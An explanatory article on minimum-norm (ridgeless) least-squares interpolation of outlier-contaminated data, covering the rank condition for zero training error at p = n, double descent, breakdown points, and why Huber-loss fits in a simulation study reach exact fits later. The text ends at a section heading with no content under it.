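# Minimum-norm interpolation of contaminated data in overparameterised regression: when and why training error vanishes

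## What are minimum-norm interpolation and contaminated data?

Linear regression predicts a numerical response by multiplying each measured feature by a coefficient and adding the products. When the features outnumber the data points, many sets of coefficients can reproduce every training response exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the shortest coefficient vector. Contaminated data contain some grossly wrong values, caused for example by a misplaced decimal point or a failed sensor, and an exact fit reproduces those errors too. Specialists in classical robust statistics consider such a fit nearly worthless, but research on very large models since about 2018 has given reasons to doubt this.

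### The linear model and its errors

The data consist of n training points. Point i has a response yᵢ, which is a single number, and a feature vector xᵢ with p entries. The linear model assumes

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ,

where β is the unknown vector of true coefficients and εᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Stacking the responses into a vector y, and the feature vectors as rows into an n-by-p matrix X, turns the n equations into one: y = Xβ + ε. Many of the true coefficients may be zero, and s denotes the number of features that truly affect the response.

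The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the true signal xᵀβ divided by the noise variance σ². If the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, the signal has variance ‖β‖², the squared Euclidean length of β, so the SNR is ‖β‖²/σ². *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses this form. At an SNR of 0.1, the noise has ten times the variance of the signal.

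The training error of a coefficient vector b is the average of (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)² over the n training points. Its test error is the expected squared error at a new point from the same distribution. Even the true β has a test error of σ², because fresh noise is unpredictable, so the more informative measure is the excess test error, which is the test error minus σ². A useful baseline is the zero predictor, which predicts zero everywhere. With centred features, its excess test error is the variance of the signal.

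### Why p > n leaves infinitely many exact fits

Least squares chooses the coefficients b that minimise the training error. Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXb = Xᵀy, and the number of solutions depends on the rank of X. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which equals the number of linearly independent columns, so it cannot exceed the smaller of n and p. If there are fewer features than points and the columns of X are linearly independent, XᵀX has an inverse and the solution is unique.

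When p > n, XᵀX has no inverse. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) explains that XᵀX is then a p-by-p matrix of rank at most n. Some nonzero vectors v therefore satisfy Xv = 0. These vectors lie in the null space of X, and adding any of them to b leaves the predictions at the training points unchanged, so if one exact fit exists, infinitely many do.

When X has full row rank (rank n), every y has at least one exact fit. If the features are Gaussian with a nondegenerate distribution, X has full row rank with probability one once p ≥ n. The interpolation threshold, the model size at which training error first reaches zero, is therefore p = n for least squares. When p > n, the exact fits form an affine subspace of dimension p − n.

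### The shortest exact fit

The minimum-norm interpolator is the member of that set with the smallest Euclidean length. Its formula is

β̂ = X⁺y,

where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. For X of full row rank the formula becomes β̂ = XᵀK⁻¹y. Here K = XXᵀ is the Gram matrix, the n-by-n table of inner products between training points.

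The estimate β̂ = XᵀK⁻¹y interpolates the data because Xβ̂ = XXᵀK⁻¹y = y. Any other exact fit has the form β̂ + v, where v is a nonzero vector in the null space of X. Since β̂ is a weighted sum of the training points' feature vectors, it lies in the row space of X and is perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras, the other fit has squared length ‖β̂‖² + ‖v‖², so β̂ has the minimum norm.

A case with two points and three features is small enough to do by hand. Let x₁ = (1, 0, 1) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1), let the true coefficients be β = (0, 0, 3), and leave out the noise, so that y = (3, 3). Then:

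- K has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and K⁻¹ is one third of the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).
- K⁻¹y = (1, 1), so β̂ = 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ = (1, 1, 2).
- The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), so the exact fits are (1, 1, 2) + t(1, 1, −1), with squared length 6 + 3t².

The true vector is one of these fits, with t = −1 and squared length 9. The minimum-norm interpolator has a smaller squared length, 6, but it spreads the effect of one feature across three. So even without noise, fitting the training data exactly does not recover β when p > n.

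### Two other routes to the same fit

Ridge regression adds a penalty on long coefficient vectors. It minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² for some λ > 0, and its solution is

β̂_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y.

The two expressions agree because Xᵀ(K + nλI) and (XᵀX + nλI)Xᵀ are the same matrix. If K has an inverse, the second expression approaches XᵀK⁻¹y as λ shrinks to zero, which is why Hastie and colleagues also call the minimum-norm fit "ridgeless" least squares. In the small example, the ridge solution is 3/(3 + 2λ) times (1, 1, 2). A penalty of λ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.6, 1.2), whose predictions are 1.2 below each training response, and λ = 0.1 gives about (0.94, 0.94, 1.88).

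Gradient descent on the squared error, started at zero, arrives at the same place without any penalty. Each step is

b_new = b_old + tXᵀ(y − Xb_old),

with a step size t no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. The correction is always Xᵀ times the current residuals, hence a weighted sum of the training points' feature vectors. Zero lies in the row space, every correction lies in the row space, and so the descent never leaves it. Meanwhile each step multiplies the residual vector by I − tK, which shrinks it towards zero when X has full row rank. The limit is an exact fit inside the row space, and only one such fit exists: the difference between two of them would lie in the row space and the null space at once, and only the zero vector does.

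With t = 1/6, gradient descent in the small example moves to (0.5, 0.5, 1), then (0.75, 0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining distance to (1, 1, 2) at every step. The limit depends on the starting point. From (1, 1, −1), which lies in the null space, gradient descent converges to (2, 2, 1). This solution also fits the data exactly but has a larger norm, because gradient descent cannot remove the null-space part of its starting point.

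### Contaminated responses and contaminated features

Suppose someone records the first response in the example as 12 instead of 3. The features are the same, so K is too, and the formula gives K⁻¹y = (7, −2) and β̂ = (7, −2, 5). The first prediction is 7 + 5 = 12 and the second is −2 + 5 = 3, so the training error is still zero. The squared length of the coefficients rises from 6 to 78, and the prediction at a new point (0, 0, 1), where the true response is 3, moves from 2 to 5.

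This is response contamination, also known as Y-contamination. The general model is y = Xβ + ε + a, where the vector a is zero except at the corrupted points. In the simplest version, a fraction q of the training points are corrupted, and the same amount c is added to each of their responses. Since the interpolator is linear in y, its coefficients are the sum of X⁺(Xβ + ε), the fit to the clean data, and X⁺a, the fit to the outliers alone, which is (6, −3, 3) in the example. This holds wherever the errors come from. *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ₂ interpolator* (2020) accordingly analyses the same estimator with errors that may be deterministic, heavy-tailed or adversarial.

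Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, separate prediction at new points from prediction of fresh responses at the training points. At the training points, any interpolator of clean data has an excess error of exactly σ², because it repeats the old noise. If a fraction q of the responses have outliers of size c, the excess error there is σ² + qc². This sum, called the effective noise variance, is the ordinary noise variance plus the mean square of the outliers, and it summarises the scale of the problem. At new points the excess error can be much smaller or much larger, depending on how the fit behaves between the training points.

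In feature contamination, or X-contamination, some entries of X contain gross errors but the responses are correct. Unlike an outlier in y, an outlier in X changes the Gram matrix, so its effect on the coefficients is not a separate additive term.

It also matters whether the corruption depends on the features. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, call response contamination oblivious if its distribution is independent of the features and adaptive if it may vary with them. A sensor that fails at random produces the oblivious kind. Someone who knows the features can produce the adaptive kind, for instance by adding to each chosen response a large multiple of that point's first feature, so that all the corrupted points support the same false coefficient. Both kinds leave X clean, whereas in Peter Huber's classical model each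 data point has a fixed probability of coming from an arbitrary distribution over features and response together.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is a standard measure in robust statistics of how much contamination an estimator can withstand. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, uses the finite-sample version due to Donoho and Huber. In this version, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m of the n sample points with arbitrary values can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

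In least squares, changing one response can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Adding c to response i moves the minimum-norm interpolator by c times the i-th column of X⁺. When X has full row rank, that column is nonzero because X maps it to the i-th unit vector, so the movement grows without bound as c increases. In the small example, the movement is c(2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which has length about 0.82c. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n. Statisticians say least squares has a breakdown point of zero because 1/n tends to zero as the sample grows.

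Other estimators can have a much higher breakdown point than least squares when there are many data points. For regression-equivariant estimators, whose estimate shifts by v whenever one adds xᵢᵀv to every response, the highest possible breakdown point is (⌊(n − p)/2⌋ + 1)/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This approaches one half as n grows with p fixed. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) reports that least trimmed squares, which fits only the points with the smallest residuals, can attain this maximum. At p = n, where exact fitting begins, the formula gives 1/n, so no estimator of this kind has a higher breakdown point than least squares. The breakdown point also describes the worst case, with outliers of unlimited size, so it doesn't measure how much outliers of a fixed size damage the average prediction.

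### Double descent

The more favourable view of exact fitting comes from a different literature. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the term double descent for test error that first falls as a model gains features, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. In one demonstration, they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a growing number of random wave-shaped features, choosing the minimum-norm solution wherever the exact fit was not unique. They attributed the second fall to the norm, because a richer set of features allows exact fits with smaller coefficients, which tend to be smoother functions.

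Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace double descent to 1989, before it had that name. Vallet and co-workers found it that year in simulations with the pseudo-inverse solution, varying the number of training points instead of the number of features. Opper and co-workers published a first theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Duin published curves for real data that look much like later double descent curves.

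### A simulation that combines the two

Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, combines the two literatures by training on contaminated data and testing on clean data. The basic scenarios use 50 training points, 50 test points and Gaussian features with mean zero. Exactly 20 features affect the response, with coefficients drawn from either a standard normal distribution or a uniform distribution between 1 and 2. The number of features in the fit, p, ranges from 5 to 5,000. When p exceeds 20, the additional features do not affect the response. When p is below 20, Werner still generates the responses from all 20 relevant features but gives the regression only a random selection of p of them, so the fit lacks part of the signal.

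Werner sets the noise level in each generated sample to give an SNR of 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, then adds the contamination, so the SNR always describes the clean data. Response contamination adds c = 100 to a randomly chosen fraction q of the training responses, where q is 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. Feature contamination adds 100 to a tenth of the cells in the same fraction of rows, with the columns chosen separately for each row. Neither procedure uses the feature values to decide what to contaminate, so the response contamination is oblivious. The test data contain ordinary noise but no outliers.

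An outlier of 100 is roughly 5 to 50 standard deviations of the noise, depending on the SNR and the distribution of the coefficients. With independent features and normal coefficients, the signal has an average variance of 20, so σ² is about 4 at an SNR of 5 and about 200 at an SNR of 0.1. Uniform coefficients have a mean square of 7/3, which raises the signal variance to about 47 and the two noise variances to about 9 and 467. The outliers add 1,000 to the effective noise variance at q = 0.1, 2,400 at q = 0.25 and 5,000 at q = 0.5. The figure at q = 0.25 is below 2,500 because a quarter of 50 points rounds down to 12.

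Werner runs all the basic scenarios a second time with correlated features, whose covariance matrix is the identity plus 0.25 in every entry. Each feature then has variance 1.25, and any two have a correlation of 0.2. Another variant keeps the features independent but moves their mean from 0 to 5. Two larger variants have 200 training points and contaminate only the responses:

| | Basic scenarios | Larger variants |
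|---|---|---|
| Training points, test points | 50, 50 | 200, 200 |
| Largest number of features | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Contamination | none, responses or features | responses |
| Fraction q | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 |
| Outlier size c | 100 | 100 or 10,000 |

At q = 0.75 and 0.9, most of the training responses are wrong, which exceeds the one-half limit for any method that requires most responses to be correct. Raising c to 10,000 multiplies the mean square of the outliers by 10,000.

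Werner computes the minimum-norm interpolator directly as X⁺y and, in the basic scenarios, compares it with regression methods designed to resist outliers. Each scenario has 500 repetitions, and the curves plot the average training error, the average test error and the distance between estimated and true coefficients against p.

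## How many features does it take for training error to reach zero?

If the features have continuous distributions, the training error of least squares first reaches zero when the number of features p equals the number of training points n. This threshold does not depend on the SNR or on the number or size of the outliers, because the set of responses that least squares can fit exactly depends only on X. Noise and outliers do raise the training error at every model size below p = n, sometimes by a factor of hundreds.

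### Exact fits and the rank of X

For any coefficients b, the predictions Xb at the training points are a weighted sum of the columns of X. All such sums form the column space of X, a subspace of the n-dimensional space that contains y. The least-squares predictions are the point in the column space nearest to y. That point is the orthogonal projection Py, where P = XX⁺, so the training error is ‖(I − P)y‖²/n. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) also describes the training error as the part of y that lies outside the space the features span.

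Least squares fits every possible y exactly if and only if X has rank n. Each direction of the proof takes a line or two:

- If X has rank n, its column space is an n-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, and therefore the whole of it. Then Py = y for every y. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, derive the exact fit from the same rank condition, which they assume in addition to p ≥ n.
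- If X has rank below n, some nonzero vector u is perpendicular to every column. For the response vector y = u the projection is zero, and the training error is ‖u‖²/n, which is positive.

When the rank is below n, only response vectors in the column space have an exact fit. Noise with a continuous distribution puts y there with probability zero. But noise-free responses y = Xβ lie in the column space as soon as the fit includes all s relevant features, so the training error reaches zero at p = s, which would be 20 in Werner's design. A single outlier moves that point from s to n, and further outliers do not move it again.

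In the two-point example, the third feature alone, whose column is (1, 1), fits the clean responses (3, 3) exactly with a coefficient of 3. If the first response is recorded as 12, the best coefficient is 7.5, the residuals are 4.5 and −4.5, and the training error is 20.25. Adding the first feature, whose column is (1, 0), raises the rank to 2, and coefficients of 9 on the first feature and 3 on the third fit both responses exactly. The same two features would also be enough if the first response were recorded as 12,000.

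It remains to show when X has rank n. The rank cannot exceed p, so p ≥ n is necessary. *On Optimal Interpolation In Linear Regression* (2021) gives a short proof that it is also sufficient when the features are continuous. The rank falls below n only if some training point's feature vector lies in the span of the others. The probability of this is at most the sum, over the n points, of each point's probability of lying in the span of the other n − 1. When p ≥ n, that span is a subspace of lower dimension than the feature space and has zero volume, so a feature vector with a probability density falls in it with probability zero. A lemma in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that a matrix with independently drawn columns that have densities has, with probability one, the largest rank its shape allows. Applied to the transpose of X, whose columns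 are the training points, the lemma gives rank min(n, p), whether p is below n or not.

The argument also covers Werner's feature contamination. Adding 100 to some cells, chosen without regard to their values, shifts their Gaussian distribution but leaves it continuous, so the feature matrix still has rank n at p = n.

### The height of the curve below p = n

Suppose that p < n and that the fit includes all the relevant features. Since (I − P)X = 0, the signal leaves no residual, and the residual vector is (I − P)(ε + a). Its expected size follows from a symmetry. If the features are independent Gaussians with mean zero, rotating the n-dimensional response space does not change the distribution of X. The average of P over random draws of X must therefore be unchanged by every rotation, and only multiples of the identity matrix have that property. The trace gives the multiple. As Patil and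 colleagues show, the trace of P equals the trace of XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹, which is p, so the average of P is (p/n)I. For any error vector e that does not depend on X,

E‖(I − P)e‖² = (1 − p/n)‖e‖².

Now let e = ε + a. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the outliers, so the cross term averages out and the mean square of e is σ² + qc², the effective noise variance. Hence

expected training error = (1 − p/n)(σ² + qc²).

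The outliers need not be Gaussian or have mean zero, because the expected training error depends on them only through their mean square. Each additional feature lowers this error by 1/n of the effective noise variance, even if the feature is unrelated to the response.

When p < s, the fit lacks part of the signal. Dar and colleagues show that with independent Gaussian features, the contribution of the omitted ones acts as additional noise that is independent of the features in the fit. Its variance is the sum of the squared omitted coefficients, so the formula becomes

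expected training error = (1 − p/n)(σ² + qc² + ‖β_omitted‖²).

With 20 standard normal coefficients and a random selection of p features, the last term averages 20 − p. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) derive an expression of the same form, in the large-sample limit, for a model that compresses the features and then runs a regression on the compressed version.

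The following values are for 50 training points, a signal variance of 20 and σ² = 4, which gives an SNR of 5. In the contaminated case, five of the training responses are 100 too high, so qc² = 1,000.

| Features p | Expected training error, clean | Expected training error, contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.1 | 917.1 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 811.2 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 602.4 |
| 25 | 2 | 502 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 200.8 |
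| 49 | 0.08 | 20.08 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 25, for example, half of the effective noise variance remains, which is half of 4 for the clean data and half of 1,004 for the contaminated data. The contaminated error is 251 times the clean error from p = 20 to p = 49. At an SNR of 0.1, the noise variance is 200 and the ratio is only 6, because the noise already accounts for much of the error.

The drop at the threshold can be very large. With 200 training points, q = 0.9 and c = 10,000, the mean square of the outliers is 90 million. The expected training error is about 450,000 at p = 199 and zero at p = 200.

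The trace of P also determines how much of an outlier remains in its own residual. Adding c to response i moves the fitted value there by c times the i-th diagonal entry of P, and these entries average p/n. An outlier of 100 therefore leaves an average residual of about 50 at p = 25, about 20 at p = 40 and about 2 at p = 49. A large residual stops being a reliable sign of a corrupted response well before the threshold.

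### Training errors in Werner's simulation

Werner's results for the minimum-norm interpolator are consistent with this account. In the basic scenarios with 50 training points, the average training error reaches zero at the threshold at all four SNRs, whether the data are clean, the responses are contaminated or the features are contaminated. When p is small, the error is higher with contaminated responses than with clean data or contaminated features. Werner's Huber fits, which limit the influence of large residuals, reach zero training error only at larger p.

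The simulation locates the threshold less precisely than the algebra. Werner's grid of model sizes goes from 40 to 50 to 60 features, so the curves show only that the error reaches zero somewhere above 40 features and by 50. Werner writes in one place that the error vanishes "once p > n" and in another that it vanishes at p = n. The rank argument shows that it already vanishes at p = n.

With 200 training points, the plotted training error seems to vanish before p = 200. Werner attributes this to R's plot function, and the formula supports that explanation. At p = 150, the last model size on the grid before 200, a quarter of the effective noise variance should remain, or at least 250 when c = 100 and q = 0.1. Raising c to 10,000 makes the training errors much larger for p below the threshold but does not change the shape of the curves, even in runs where 90% of the responses are wrong.

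With correlated features, Werner finds curves of the same shape but with higher values. Once all the relevant features are in the fit, the increase comes entirely from a larger noise variance σ². Correlation increases the variance of the signal, from 20 to 25 on average for normal coefficients and from about 47 to about 272 for uniform ones, and Werner scales the noise to the signal to keep the SNR fixed. The factor 1 − p/n is unchanged, because Werner's covariance matrix is invertible and so the correlated features have the same column space as a set of independent ones.

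### Cases where the threshold is not p = n

All the exceptions come from the rank of X or from the choice of model.

If two training points have identical features but different responses, no coefficients can fit both, and X has rank at most n − 1 however many features it has. Shen and colleagues prove that X⁺y is the shortest least-squares solution for any rank, so the formula still applies, but it predicts the average of the two responses at both points. If every other point is fitted exactly, the training error is (y₁ − y₂)²/(2n). When an outlier makes the two responses differ by 100 in a sample of 50 points, this error is 100 however large p is. Without an outlier, the error averages σ²/n, or 0.08 in the example. Continuous features produce duplicates with probability zero, but rounded measurements, repeated experiments and features with only a few categories routinely produce them.

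Features that are linear combinations of other features add to p but not to the rank. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrates this in linear regression by adding redundant features in a fixed proportion to the original ones. With one redundant feature for each original, the effective number of features is p/2, so fitting 50 training points exactly takes 100 features. Similarly, the model of Njaradi and colleagues projects the features onto m directions estimated from separate unlabelled data, and its threshold is m = n regardless of the original number of features. If the features lie in a subspace with fewer than n dimensions, noisy responses never have an exact fit. Gaussian features with a singular covariance matrix still allow an exact fit if the matrix has rank at least n, which *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026)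 assumes.

Nonlinear transformations can have the opposite effect, because they create features that are not linear combinations of the inputs. In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta (2020) simulated 512 training points with 128 input features. A linear fit to those inputs could have a rank of at most 128. Rocks and Mehta instead passed random combinations of the inputs through a nonlinear function, and the training error reached zero when the number of these features reached 512.

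With an intercept, n − 1 features are enough for training error to reach zero, because the constant term adds a column of ones to X. Song (2025), in *Design-Based Finite-Sample Analysis for Regression Adjustment*, defines the corresponding minimum-norm estimator, which minimises the length of the coefficient vector excluding the intercept. For Gaussian features with p ≥ n, Song's formula for the intercept becomes a weighted average of the responses, 1ᵀK⁻¹y / 1ᵀK⁻¹1, where 1 is the vector of ones.

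An intercept also lowers the curve, because it absorbs the average outlier. The expected training error becomes

(1 − p/(n − 1)) · ((1 − 1/n)σ² + q(1 − q)c²),

in which the variance of the outliers replaces their mean square. In the worked example this gives about 443 instead of 502 at p = 25, and zero instead of 20 at p = 49. Werner's interpolator has no intercept.

Centring the features by subtracting their sample means makes every column of X sum to zero, so the rank is at most n − 1 for every p. If the analyst also centres the responses, they lie in the same (n − 1)-dimensional space, and the training error reaches zero at p = n − 1, just as it does with an intercept. If the analyst centres only the features and fits no intercept, the predictions at the training points average zero. The residuals therefore average to the mean response, and the training error can't fall below the square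 of that mean. With five outliers of 100 among 50 responses, the mean is about 10, so the training error can't fall below about 100. With clean data in the same example, this lower bound is about 0.5.

### Why the coefficients are so large at p = n

At p = n − 1, the features span all but one direction of the response space. Call the missing direction u, a vector of length one. The whole training error lies along it, so (uᵀy)² is n times the training error, or on average 50 × 20.08 = 1,004 in the contaminated example. Now add a feature whose column of values is z. The previous columns contribute nothing along u, so the new feature alone must account for that part of y, and an exact fit requires its coefficient to be

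b = uᵀy / uᵀz.

The numerator has a typical size of about 32 (the square root of 1,004), compared with 2 for clean data. The denominator is a standard normal variable because z is unrelated to u. Its absolute value is below 0.1 about 8% of the time, and dividing by it then multiplies the size of the numerator by more than ten. The true coefficient of this feature is zero, but the fitted coefficient has a median absolute value of about 32. The step that removes the last of the training error therefore also makes the coefficients large.

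Singular values describe the same effect for the whole matrix. Write X as a sum of terms sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the singular values sᵢ are positive, the vectors uᵢ are perpendicular directions in the response space and the vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the feature space. Then β̂ is the sum of (uᵢᵀy/sᵢ)vᵢ, so a small singular value greatly magnifies whatever part of the noise and outliers lies along its direction. The eigenvalues of K are the squares of the singular values when p ≥ n. A lemma in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (2026) states the resulting bound:

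‖β̂‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖²/λ_min(K),

where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K.

The smallest singular value of the feature matrix is lowest at the threshold, p = n. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding a feature never raises this value while p < n and never lowers it once p ≥ n. For 50 points with independent standard Gaussian features, it is roughly 2 at p = 25, has a median of about 0.08 at p = 50, and is about 3 at p = 100 and 64 at p = 5,000. Adding features beyond n therefore keeps the training error at zero but lets the model fit the same responses with smaller coefficients.

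Werner's coefficient errors follow this pattern. The sum of absolute differences between the estimated and true coefficients peaks at p = n and falls steadily afterwards, with or without contamination. But the height of the peak means little. Dar and colleagues show that with Gaussian features and any noise, the expected prediction does not exist at p = n, and its variance is infinite at p = n − 1 and p = n + 1. An average over 500 repetitions at p = 50 therefore depends heavily on the few draws in which X is closest to singular. Small singular values of X also produce the peak in test error.

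Near-singularity can also prevent an exact fit on a computer. Software for the pseudo-inverse treats very small singular values as zero, because dividing by them would magnify rounding errors. Werner uses the R function ginv, which keeps only singular values larger than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest one, according to the source code in RDocumentation's *ginv*. The default cut-off in Python's NumPy library is 10⁻¹⁵. If the software drops a direction uᵢ, the part of y along it stays in the residuals and adds (uᵢᵀy)²/n to the training error.

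The default cutoff in ginv, below which it discards singular values, should almost never matter in Werner's simulation. At n = p = 50 the largest singular value is about 14, so the smallest would have to fall below about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which happens in roughly one or two draws per million. Near-duplicate points are a more realistic cause of such a small singular value. Suppose the feature vectors of two points are 10⁻⁸ apart and one of the responses has an outlier of 100. By default, ginv treats the points as duplicates and leaves a training error of about 100. NumPy's default keeps the direction that separates them and fits both responses up to rounding error, but this requires a coefficient vector with a norm of about 10¹⁰.

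## When does training error reach zero later, or never?

The minimum-norm interpolator reaches zero training error at p = n however noisy the responses are, but other ways of fitting the same linear model may reach it later or never. In Werner's simulation, fits with the Huber loss reach zero only at a larger p, which depends on the SNR and the contamination. Fits with the Tukey loss, and fits that leave out suspicious points, never reach it. An exact fit exists in all these cases because its existence depends only on the rank of X, so the differences come from the loss and the software that minimises it. In classifiers and neural networks, noise can also change whether an exact fit exists.

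### Losses that limit the influence of outliers

Under least squares, the derivative of the loss grows in proportion to the residual r, so a gross outlier pulls hard on the coefficients. The Huber loss limits this pull. It is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

L(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and L(r) = δ|r| − δ²/2 if |r| > δ.

Its derivative equals r up to δ and stays at δ from there on. The Tukey loss levels off completely:

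L(r) = 1 − [1 − (r/k)²]³ if |r| ≤ k, and L(r) = 1 if |r| > k.

Under Tukey's biweight loss, a point's influence is greatest at a residual of k/√5 and falls to zero at k. Least trimmed squares keeps the squared loss but sums only the h smallest squared residuals, so the other n − h points have no influence.

Werner sets δ = 1.345 and k = 4.685, the standard values that retain 95% of the efficiency of least squares under Gaussian noise. Those values assume noise with a standard deviation of one. In the simulation σ is between about 2 and 22, so if the thresholds apply to raw residuals, many ordinary residuals exceed them.

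Werner trims with sparse least trimmed squares (SLTS), which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and here keeps half of the points. The comparison also includes RRBoost, a robust form of boosting, which builds a prediction by adding up many small models. Two hybrid methods first select a supposedly clean subset, one using SLTS and the other RRBoost, and then fit the minimum-norm interpolator to that subset only. The training errors below are averages over all 50 training points, for independent features with mean zero.

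| Method | Clean data | Contaminated responses | Contaminated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | zero from p = n | zero from p = n | zero from p = n |
| Huber loss | zero from some p > n | zero from some p > n | zero later as q rises, at up to p = 1,250 |
| Tukey loss | nearly constant | nearly constant | rises with p at q = 0.25 and 0.5 |
| SLTS | rises after p = 20 | nearly constant, and high at q = 0.5 | falls but stays above zero |
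| Interpolator on the SLTS subset | falls slightly | nearly constant at q = 0.1 and 0.25, falls after p = 20 at q = 0.5 | falls but stays above zero |
| RRBoost | lowest at p = 20, then slightly higher | falls slightly | falls slightly |

With 200 training points and response outliers of 100, the Huber training error vanishes at around p = 500. When the outliers are 10,000, the curves have a similar shape but begin their main fall much later. The error also vanishes much later when the features have a mean of 5 instead of 0.

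### The Huber loss has its minimum at the exact fits

The Huber loss is zero when the residual r is zero and positive otherwise. When p ≥ n and X has rank n, some coefficient vector makes every residual zero, so the minimum total loss is zero. The global minimisers are therefore exactly the interpolators, whatever the value of δ and however large the outliers.

An algorithm minimising the Huber loss can't converge to a solution with nonzero residuals either. The gradient of the total loss is −Xᵀψ(r), where ψ(r) is the vector of derivatives at the n residuals. If X has rank n, the gradient is zero only when every entry of ψ(r) is zero, which for the Huber loss means that every residual is zero. If a Huber fit with such an X has positive training error, the optimisation has not converged.

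Werner's iteration counts support this. Near p = n, the Huber fits use all 100 iterations that Werner allows, and they do so over a wider range of p as q increases.

The fitting procedure's starting value also affects when training error reaches zero. Robust regression programs often use iteratively reweighted least squares, which alternates between fitting the data and giving less weight to points with large residuals. Werner notes that when p > n, starting this procedure from the least-squares fit would return the minimum-norm interpolator, because that fit's residuals are already zero. Werner therefore used a different program but does not report its starting value. If that program had started from an exact fit, the training error would have been zero from p = n.

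### One coefficient at a time

Werner describes the replacement as gradient descent and identifies it as the function huber.reg in the R package MTE, in the version of 9 April 2023. But in a later release, the function's source code (*R/Huber.R*) uses coordinate descent, which changes one coefficient at a time. For each coefficient in order, the function holds the others fixed and searches within 1 of the current value for the value that minimises the total Huber loss. It stops when a full sweep through the coefficients changes none of them by 10⁻⁴ or more, or after 20 sweeps. Werner reports the same stopping rule, but with the limit raised to 100 sweeps.

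The April 2023 version probably worked in the same way. The package page, *Maximum Tangent Likelihood Estimation for Robust Linear Regression and Variable Selection* (Li and Qin, 2025), lists version 1.2 in April 2023 and only one later release, version 1.2.1 in May 2025. The latest change is described as "updated to fix NOTES", and a NOTE is the mildest kind of complaint from R's automatic package checks. The manual for version 1.2, R-universe's *Maximum Tangent Likelihood Estimation for Robust Linear Regression and Variable Selection* (2023), is dated 8 April 2023 and lists the same arguments for huber.reg as the later release, including a required starting value, but it doesn't explain how the function searches.

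The iteration counts also suggest that Werner's Huber fits used coordinate descent. When p is much larger than n and the features are clean, K is close to p times the identity matrix. A gradient step of the usual size, one over the largest eigenvalue of K, then lowers a large residual by at most about δ = 1.345. An outlier of 100 would need at least 74 such steps, and an outlier of 10,000 more than 7,400. But with contaminated responses and p = 5,000, the fits stop after fewer than 10 iterations on average. Coordinate descent could need so few because each iteration would be a sweep of 5,000 separate adjustments.

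The limit of 1 per sweep could explain why larger outliers delay the exact fit. Starting from zero, no coefficient can exceed 100 after 100 sweeps. Every exact fit is at least as long as the minimum-norm interpolator β̂, so at least one of its p coefficients has an absolute value of ‖β̂‖/√p or more. For independent Gaussian features and responses dominated by outliers, the average of ‖β̂‖² is about

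‖y‖²/(p − n − 1).

With 200 training points, q = 0.9 and c = 10,000, ‖y‖² is about 1.8 × 10¹⁰. At p = 500, the minimum-norm interpolator has norm about 7,760, so every exact fit has at least one coefficient of magnitude 347 or more. The search could not reach a coefficient that large in 100 sweeps. This lower bound on the largest coefficient falls to 100 only at about p = 1,450, or at about p = 560 if q = 0.1. With c = 100, the bound is already far below 100 at p = 250.

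Feature contamination causes a different difficulty by limiting coordinate descent to tiny steps in the contaminated columns. If a cell of X has 100 added to it, changing that column's coefficient by 0.01 moves the prediction for the affected point by about 1. Coordinate descent can take steps of ordinary size only in columns without contaminated cells.

At q = 0.5, 25 rows each have errors in a tenth of their cells, so about 7% of columns (0.9²⁵) contain no errors. That is about 4 columns at p = 50, 36 at p = 500 and 90 at p = 1,250. At q = 0.1, only five rows have errors, and 59% of columns contain none. If the search relies on these error-free columns to fit the uncontaminated points, it should need many more features at q = 0.5 than at q = 0.1, which is the pattern Werner found.

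*Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional* (2025) describes coordinate descent's performance in sparse high-dimensional regression as outstanding, but says few studies have tried it for penalised robust regression. It lists highly correlated features and heavy-tailed data among the hard cases.

### Zero training error without the shortest coefficients

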